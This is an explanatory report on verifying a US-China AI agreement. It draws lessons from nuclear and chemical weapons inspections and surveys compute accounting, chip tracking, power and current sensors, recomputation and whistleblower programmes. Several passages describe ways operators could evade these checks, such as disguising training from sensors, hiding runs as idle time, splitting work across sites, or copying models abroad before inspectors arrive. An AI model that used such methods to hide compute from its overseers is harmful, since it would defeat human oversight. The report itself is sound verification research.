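China has never exchanged nuclear inspections with the United States. It has long resisted formal talks on limits, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join such talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

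Warhead estimates support part of this argument. In 2025 independent researchers estimated that China had about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300. A freeze would have locked in that gap, while an equal limit at New START's level would have let China more than double its force. Providing an accurate list of bases would also be riskier for Beijing than it was for Moscow, because a small arsenal depends more on secrecy to survive an attack. This reason is weakening as China's arsenal grows.

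China cannot keep its nuclear forces entirely secret, because satellites can photograph its missile sites. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 silos in three new fields. They could count the silos, much as the superpowers did under SALT I, but could not see how many held missiles.

American and Chinese officials last held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association notes two small changes since then. Officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, and in Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which, if his account is right, means Beijing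 is at least discussing terms.

China has more experience of international checks. Since 1989 it has had a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. China decides which plants are eligible, and the agency chooses among them but has inspected only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. None of this covers China's weapons programme. China also stopped its voluntary yearly reports on civilian plutonium after 2017.

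China also takes part in monitoring for the test ban treaty, which it has signed but, like the United States, not ratified. The planned worldwide network includes 11 stations and a laboratory in China, and the first Chinese station was certified in December 2016. China was more cautious about on-site inspections. In the negotiations, it wanted each one to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's executive council. The final text requires 30 of 51 votes.

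The closest China has come to military inspections with a rival is probably a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states. It limits conventional forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and lets each side inspect the other's. China has therefore accepted foreign inspectors when the rules applied to both sides and the area was well away from its most sensitive weapons.

### What carries over to AI

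Non-interference would be the easiest rule to copy. The United States and China could promise not to blind satellites that photograph data centres, and not to disguise the buildings or their power supplies. Neither country would have to admit inspectors. As with the Minuteman shelters, they would need to agree on what counts as normal construction, because many ordinary data centres have few windows and tight security.

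Next, each side might declare its largest data centres and the number of AI chips in each, and the other could compare the list with satellite pictures and power use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier, entering it in a registry and auditing chips at random. He notes that one to three companies control many of the steps in making AI chips, while goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A registry could therefore start at the factory, where the INF monitors worked, but it would also have to include Chinese chip factories.

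Chips are harder to control than missiles because they are smaller. Under New START, a base under inspection had to hold back only vehicles large enough to carry a missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring wherever someone gathers more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which one van could carry, so enforcing that limit would mean searching almost every vehicle. Enforcing a limit of tens of thousands of chips would be much closer to the problem that satellites solved in 1972.

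Counting does not work at all for the AI models themselves, because they can be copied and moved in minutes. An SS-20 missile weighed about 37 tonnes, and the Soviet Union needed a factory to make another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. New START gave a base one hour to stop moving its weapons after inspectors chose to visit it. In that hour, an operator could send a copy of the model abroad and still have the original on site when the inspectors arrived.

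AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector that inspectors used on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can repeat. Researchers who study the inside of AI models cannot yet prove what a model will do in a way that all other experts would accept. Confirming that a model has been destroyed is no easier. American inspectors who watched a crew burn an SS-20 knew that the Soviet Union had one fewer missile, but Chinese inspectors who watched an American company erase a dangerous model would not know whether other copies remained.

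## How chemical weapons inspections reach into private industry

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could stay outside the factory because they were looking for large missiles with no civilian use. Chemical inspectors have a harder job because a pesticide plant uses many of the same reactors and raw materials as a nerve agent plant, a private company usually owns it, and competitors would pay for its recipes. Inspectors at AI companies would face the same difficulties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and China already admit international inspectors to commercial plants.

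### From a ban on use to a treaty with inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. The protocol had no inspectors and no procedure for investigating an accusation. Italy and Iraq had both joined, but Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranian forces from 1984 onwards, but the Security Council imposed no penalty on Iraq.

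In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty that would let inspectors into almost any site at short notice. The Soviet Union objected until 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted the idea. American agencies then began to worry about what Soviet inspectors might see, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules.

Meanwhile, in September 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and visits. FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes the stages. By February 1991 the two sides had exchanged general data and visited military and civilian sites that the host had chosen. In 1994 they exchanged detailed data, and each could then make five inspections at sites picked from the other's list: two routine inspections, one trial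 challenge inspection and two full challenge inspections. The Convention had already opened for signature, so the detailed stage came too late to influence the text, but it gave inspectors practice.

On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and to cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. They wanted to start destroying weapons without waiting for a worldwide treaty, according to the preamble published by FAS. The agreement never took effect. The two sides did not finish the inspection rules, Russia struggled to pay for destruction, and in 1996 Russia said it had outlived its usefulness.

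Even so, the Pentagon was preparing to end production within weeks of the signing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*, Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution said this was consistent with the agreement, but added that asking Congress for more money would have made no financial or military sense. So the agreement was probably only part of the reason.

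The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague. The OPCW now has 193 members.

### What trial inspections taught, and why companies came round

From the late 1980s, governments held dozens of trial inspections at working chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials showed that bookkeeping alone could not prove compliance. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and can measure its output only to within 1%, 100 tonnes could go missing without the loss being detectable in the accounts. Inspectors also had to take samples and look for equipment a pesticide plant would not normally need, such as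 unusually heavy ventilation.

Britain tried out challenge inspections at its own government sites, including very secret ones. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the results at a workshop recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002). The British concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if staff prepared the site carefully. They also advised hosts to admit when they didn't know an answer, because a wrong one would damage their credibility. Hosts could also be too helpful, since inspectors became suspicious when they felt led around.

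Tucker points out that the trials in Britain and seven other countries used teams of only about ten people. A real inspection of a large complex might need many more. The workshop's hypothetical case needed 30 inspectors, but the available flights had seats for only ten passengers at a time.

Chemical companies had several reasons to support the treaty. Western firms had sold ingredients and equipment to Iraq, and a German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Other companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also preferred one set of rules to different export controls in each country. In September 1989, industry representatives at a conference in Canberra promised to help negotiators finish the treaty.

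Trade gave American companies another reason to support the Convention. The main American industry association estimated that if the United States stayed out, the treaty's limits on trade with countries that had not joined could cost the association's members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

Companies also helped write the rules. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, which handles inspections there, says there were intensive consultations with the chemical industry before the Convention entered into force. Companies' involvement in the negotiations led to an annex on protecting confidential information. The annex is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

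### A ban defined by purpose

The Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon, rather than banning a fixed list of poisons, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but a single cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a bomb.

In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog and not on the Convention's lists. The OPCW's Director-General replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that using any toxic chemical to kill someone makes it a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

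The lists, called schedules, help inspectors decide where to look. They sort chemicals by danger and by how much industry uses them. Another category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Minimum notice of a routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none, apart from research | 24 hours | 11 |
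| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 48 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War | Plastics and pesticides | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | A plant making more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year | Very many | 120 hours | 130 |

An AI agreement could use the same division. It might ban a purpose, such as helping to make biological weapons, and use a threshold only to determine which training runs must be declared. Updating the threshold could still be slow. The Convention's members first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, more than twenty years after it took effect.

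### Declarations and routine inspections

Each year companies tell their own government which chemicals they have made or used above certain amounts. The government sends a declaration to the OPCW, which chooses plants to visit. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals at the plant, according to guidance from India's national authority (NACWC, 2024).

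The host government has 12 hours to get the team from the airport to the plant, where staff have up to three hours to brief it on the site and its safety rules, according to the American Chemical Society (ACS). The inspectors then tour the plant, ask questions, look at records and may take samples. They can set their analysis equipment to recognise only chemicals on the Convention's lists, so it shows whether a sample contains a nerve agent or its traces without revealing the rest of the company's recipe. The green or red light that physicists designed for warhead inspections works in a similar way, but chemical inspectors have used theirs in practice.

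The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomes the 2027 figure as a return to an earlier level.

These visits cover only a small part of the industry. In recent years, roughly 4,000 plants in the "other" category have been open to inspection. If the OPCW chose among them evenly, 130 visits a year would give each plant about a 3% chance of inspection each year. A plant that broke the rules for five years would have about a 15% chance of a visit, and the inspectors might still miss the breach. Routine inspections are probably most useful for keeping declarations honest and making it inconvenient to use a well-known plant for weapons.

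China has a lot of experience with this system. It had received 467 inspections by the end of 2016, 107 of them concerning chemical weapons that Japanese forces left there in the Second World War. In 2016, inspectors visited 28 sites connected with China's own chemical industry. Beijing has a strong interest in the treaty because it obliges Japan to destroy the abandoned weapons. By January 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. Beijing would be more likely to accept an AI agreement if inspections brought China some similar benefit.

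The inspectors have also confirmed the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states declared stocks, and the United States was the last to finish destroying its own, in July 2023 (Wyoming Public Media, *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means*, 2023). These stocks totalled 72,304 tonnes. According to NACWC, states also declared 97 former weapons plants, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. These figures exclude the Syrian weapons that inspectors found in 2026.

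In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full share. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that she would pause operations in December (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if it depended on one large funder that it also had to inspect.

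### Challenge inspections and managed access

A government that suspects a secret weapons plant can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared it. The host may not refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

The procedure is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may serve on the inspection team, but the accusing state may ask to send an observer. The deadlines for an undeclared site are as follows.

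| Deadline | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host gives the team access inside it |

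The host may therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time and search departing lorries, but they are not allowed to search people or private cars as they leave. These gaps are tolerable for a chemical plant because a reactor is too large to remove by car and traces of nerve agent can remain in pipes and soil for weeks. They would be much more serious for an AI laboratory, where the evidence could fit on a pocket-sized drive.

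Inside the site, the team works under *managed access*, which means the host must answer the question that led to the inspection but can protect unrelated secrets. The host can clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It can let only one inspector into a very sensitive area. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. If it covers a machine, for example, it might lift one corner of the cover or let an inspector look in from the door.

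A host with many secret buildings can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of them. Suppose a base has 20 buildings and two contain parts of a weapons laboratory. If the inspectors choose five at random, they have a 45% chance of entering at least one of the two. If they choose ten, the chance rises to 76%, though half the buildings stay closed.

The United States has given itself more protection from inspections than the treaty offers. Its 1998 law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and Washington does not let inspectors send samples abroad for analysis. If China claimed the same exceptions in an AI agreement, American critics would surely call them loopholes.

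### The search of the *Yinhe*

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Tucker discussed the reasons as early as 2002, when the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty without requesting one. A request might reveal intelligence sources, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. Inspectors might also find nothing, which the accused state would present as proof of innocence.

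In July 1993, American officials told Beijing that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both can be used to make chemical weapons. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, Gulf ports refused it entry, and it spent about three weeks at sea. The governments then agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials, with American experts advising the Saudis, searched the cargo and by 4 September had found neither chemical.

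Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. In China the case became a lasting example of American arrogance and bad intelligence. The Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and the failure to find the weapons that Iraq supposedly had in 2003 gave Chinese sceptics more examples to cite. If American officials accused a Chinese company of hiding a training run, Beijing would probably bring up the *Yinhe*.

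The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force in 1993, so the United States and China had to improvise. Its rules would have kept American experts off the inspection team. They also allow the Executive Council to consider making a state that abuses the system pay for the inspection. These rules might have made the search less humiliating for China, but they would not have improved the intelligence.

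### Syria and the Novichok attacks

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stock by the following year, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. The inspectors had doubted the declaration since 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, but they could not make Assad declare what he had left out.

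In 2018, OPCW members authorized its staff to identify who had carried out attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time any member had been penalized this way. Neither step uncovered the hidden weapons. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began opening sites to inspectors. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Members restored Syria's vote in July (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), although 19 of the 26 issues were still open in late June, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. By September the authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

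Inspectors had trouble even with a government that wanted to help. In August 2025 they learned of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a base near Aleppo and advised the Syrians to keep them safe where they were. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found pieces there that might have come from the cylinders.

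Russia's case showed the same weakness. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. Russia denied involvement.

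Britain invited OPCW experts to Salisbury, and they confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. It would have had to name a particular site, and a few grams of poison could have come from any small laboratory. Britain and its allies instead expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 members of the Convention added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. These measures evidently did not prevent another attack, since German doctors treated Navalny for poisoning with a similar agent the next year.

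### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and appeared to do civilian drug and vaccine research.

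In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the laboratory. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Wasil and colleagues cite the case as evidence against relying on states to report their own activities.

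In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would require declarations and allow visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a country determined to cheat, yet could still expose secrets held by drug companies and by American biodefence programmes. Other governments also disagreed among themselves, including over export controls. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed some of the American biodefence research, including a project to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb. US officials maintained that the project was legal, but inspectors would certainly have questioned it.

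The American objection had some basis in biology. A weapons programme can grow a useful stock from a small vial and sterilise a fermenter within hours, so an inspector has much less to find than at a chemical plant. A company also has more to lose, because a competitor who steals a few cells of a valuable strain can grow more, while one who sees a chemical reactor still has to work out how to run the process. American drug companies were therefore much less willing to accept visits than chemical companies had been.

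A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a chemical plant, but a trained model is more like a strain of bacteria, because a thief needs only one copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only verification methods that could protect models, data and code from theft.

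## Checking how AI data centres are used

Suppose the United States and China promise to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations before it starts, and to review that threshold every year. Each government would have to tell the other which company would do the training, where, and on how many chips.

A company can fairly easily prove that it carried out a declared training run, because it has the logs and the finished model. It is much harder to prove that nobody carried out another run in secret. The usual solution is *compute accounting*, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Each data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done. The other side checks the register, and the data centre then shows that its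 chips had too little unexplained time for an undeclared run.

At a single site, inspectors can leave a lot of chip time unexplained and still rule out an undeclared run. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. If a site has exactly that many chips, inspectors can rule out such a run once they have explained more than 265 days of the year's chip time, or about 73%. But a company with ten such sites might train one model across all of them, using each for only ten days. Inspectors would then have to explain more than 97% of the chip time across the ten sites.

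No single check comes close to that, so the proposals combine several:

| Check | What goes in | What it can prove | What it reveals | How ready it is | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | Chip types, numbers, owners and addresses | Nothing alone, but it gives the other side a claim to test | The rough size of a country's AI capacity | Could start now | Leaving some out |
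| Comparing the list with other evidence | Sales records, satellite pictures, power use, visits | That the list is roughly complete | Suppliers, customers and spare capacity | Mostly could start now | Smuggled chips, or many small sites |
| Devices at the site | Electric current or network traffic | That the chips do the kind of work declared | How busy the site is, and with network taps perhaps much more | Laboratory tests and early designs | Tampering, a dishonest baseline or disguised work |
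| Recomputing a sample | Saved copies of the model, with code and data | That the sampled work really happened | A great deal to the facility, but ideally only a yes or no to the other side | Pilot | Fake work that passes as real, or a leak |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff testimony | Sometimes a breach itself, more often a contradiction to follow up | Names, and what staff know | Could start soon | A small, loyal group |

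### Counting the chips

An agreement must first specify which types of chip the parties will track, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out. The paper covers only AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, and leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. A short list keeps the inspectors' job manageable, but a state could try to build a cluster from chips just outside it.

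The other side would compare the declared numbers with manufacturers' sales. Suppose manufacturers have sold a million listed chips to buyers in a country that declares 950,000. Most of the missing 50,000 may have broken or gone abroad. But 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, so even a 5% gap is too large to ignore.

Sales records would not work equally well in both countries. American officials can ask Nvidia whom it has supplied, but they have no such access to Chinese chipmakers. Google uses many of the chips it designs in its own data centres, so Chinese officials would find no record of a sale. Beijing would break the agreement if it left smuggled chips off its list, but including them would give Washington evidence of broken export laws. The United States might have to promise not to use the list against smugglers, which many in Congress would dislike.

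Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run across several sites, so a hidden site need not be very large.

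A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. The other side learns only the chip's general location, and nobody has to enter the building. However, the method requires new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. It also depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

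Power use offers a rough check from outside. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), analysts can use it to find large clusters and estimate how many operations they perform. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a bank's financial modelling. An undeclared building that uses 40 megawatts would justify a question, but the same load spread evenly across forty buildings might go unnoticed.

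### Measuring what the chips are doing

Inspectors can learn more from sensors inside a data centre than from its electricity bill. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor onto the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip trained a small model, answered requests or sat idle.

Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. According to Kimpson, two such systems were 97% and 98% accurate, but detection fell as low as 43% when the operator used a disguise that was not in the examples. Kimpson instead taught software only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8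 hours.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. When the recording included some training, the software could miss later training entirely. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. They could also run some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found this exposes only some failures.

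Kimpson also tested the detector on only a single chip training a model with 168 million parameters, not on a data centre. If each of 29,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,300 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a run above the limit would keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. An operator who adapted the disguise to the detector would be a bigger worry, because Kimpson did not test that case.

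Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied such an operator with a different method. They measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case this was 116%, so the reading set no useful limit. One disguise they worked out hid at least 41%. The maximum fell to 5.9% when inspectors could rerun the declared work and the operator faced the tightest restrictions in the study.

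If the same percentages applied to a site with 29,000 H100s, 41% would leave 150 days of chip time unexplained each year, more than enough for an undeclared run. The best figure, 5.9%, would leave about 22 days, which is too little. But five such sites together would leave 108 days, so even the best figure would not rule out an undeclared run by a large company.

Devices on the network cables could record more detail. This could help distinguish training from serving customers, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers a customer mostly needs to receive and send text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design is only schematic, and someone would still have to decide from the evidence whether the work broke a rule.

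A network tap could be more dangerous to the host than a current sensor, because parts of the model itself may pass through the cables. One protection is for the device to store only *fingerprints*, short codes it calculates from the data, while the host keeps the data itself. If the host later swaps in false records, they will not match the fingerprints. Similarly, a Russian missile base had to hand over its list of warheads before the Americans chose a missile to inspect.

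Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to other groups. The slow link would carry enough text to serve customers, but not enough data for a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train a model with very little communication between groups.

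Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from ordinary use. During this stage, a model spends much of its time answering practice tasks. Dean and Larsen classify this as internal use, and a sensor might do the same. An agreement would have to state whether the operations used to produce these answers count towards the 10²⁶ threshold. If they do, inspectors would need to know whether the company later trained on the answers, which Dean and Larsen want companies to log.

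### Running part of the work again

A register of work is useful only if inspectors can test its entries. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they say do not make AI more capable. Inspectors also need to check idle time. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 7% of a company's chip time is idle. An undeclared run at the ten sites described above would need less than 3% of the year's chip time, so a company could easily hide it by reporting that time as idle. Current sensors would be useful even if they could show only whether chips were idle.

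Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers regularly save a snapshot of the model as it trains. With one snapshot and the code and data the developer used next, inspectors can repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the following snapshot. They would choose which stretches to repeat only after the host had given them digital fingerprints of all the snapshots.

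Suppose a company divides a declared training run into 1,000 stretches, and 100 of them are false because its chips were training something else. Inspectors who repeat 20 stretches chosen at random have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the false ones. Repeating 2% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 580 H100s about 100 days. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $17 million, compared with $870 million for the chips in the original run. The building, power and guards would cost extra.

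The test would prove that the sampled work was genuine and took roughly as many operations as the company had declared. It would not show what other chips were doing at the time, so inspectors would also want the sensors.

The recomputing has to be done in a facility that neither government thinks the other controls. The facility would temporarily hold part of an unreleased model and the code that produced it, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors should therefore learn only whether the results match, just as a warhead detector shows them only a red or green light. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both sides would have to examine the facility's chips and software and agree on who guards it.

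Comparing the results is also difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The facility must therefore accept small differences, and a cheat might try to stay within them. Baker and colleagues also want researchers to develop tests to detect code and data designed to look like real training. They outline plausible solutions to every obstacle they found, but expect that people will be able to get around most of the hardware methods until research has advanced a lot.

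### Asking the people who work there

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors combined with recomputing, interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to work largely independently, so a state that defeats the sensors still risks exposure by its own employees.

Inspectors might ask several engineers separately when a declared run began, what interrupted it and which teams took part. If the answers conflicted, the inspectors could check them against the logs. A whistleblower programme would let employees report an undeclared run in confidence. Baker and colleagues propose keeping such reports private and limiting them to possible breaches of the agreed rules, so that staff could not use the programme to pass on unrelated secrets.

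The chance that an insider reports a secret run depends a lot on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret run may need fewer people.

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, even though the programme employed tens of thousands of people. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on interviews with data-centre engineers to reveal violations. Engineers would need legal protection to speak openly, and a Chinese engineer might reasonably doubt that it would last. The host government would also worry that foreign interviewers were trying to recruit spies.

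### What three reports think is feasible

MIRI's report is dated November 2024 but became more widely available in June 2025. Baker and colleagues, several of them at the American research institute RAND, published their study in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance* the same month. The three studies give different impressions of how soon anyone could check an agreement on AI.

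| Report | Could start with existing technology | Needs new equipment or research | Estimate of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, chip counts and cameras; interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secure processors beside AI chips; trusted computing facilities | Under two years to design and test one version of the added processor; years of research for most other methods |
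| Baker and colleagues | Interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence | Network taps, sensors, secure chips and trusted clusters | "Eventually", after significant progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Sharing knowledge of AI risks; pooling resources for a common project | Special devices in data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified | A few years of serious effort |

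Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would probably be feasible even if governments needed them very soon. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that developers can train models across many small sites without losing much efficiency and that armies will use the same technology for secret work. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want to cooperate, and they propose more intrusive visits to make up for missing technology.

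Checks on a promise to declare large training runs could start with lists, visits and interviews. These would probably make it hard to hide a very large, busy data centre for long. They would be much weaker evidence that nobody had trained a model across dozens of small sites, or at a declared site during hours recorded as idle in the register.

The time estimates are worryingly long for a field that moves this quickly. Training keeps becoming more efficient, so inspectors might have to monitor far more sites by the time their equipment is ready.

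Harack and colleagues expect the new infrastructure to need "major investments". Baker and colleagues list sensors, network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and small trusted clusters among the things to build. The sensors may be among the cheaper items. If each of a site's 29,000 chips needed a $1,000 sensor, the site would spend $29 million, or about 3% of the price of its chips. Persuading two governments to trust every device would probably take longer than paying for the devices.

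### The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was one of two companies building trial systems in 2026. It was working on a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, combining network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers by running it again. It was also working on power measurements and on ways to prove that an operator has wiped a computer's memory.

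Lucid Computing, a start-up, has set up racks of H100 servers in a research cluster where others can attack its verification methods. A government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This arrangement is good because a company that chose its own tests might avoid those its product would fail.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes both projects but gives no test results. The most relevant figures come from Kimpson, who used a chip that Amodo hosted. His 188 detections are encouraging for the sensor that measures current, but they don't show that taps, sensors and recomputing work together on a full rack.

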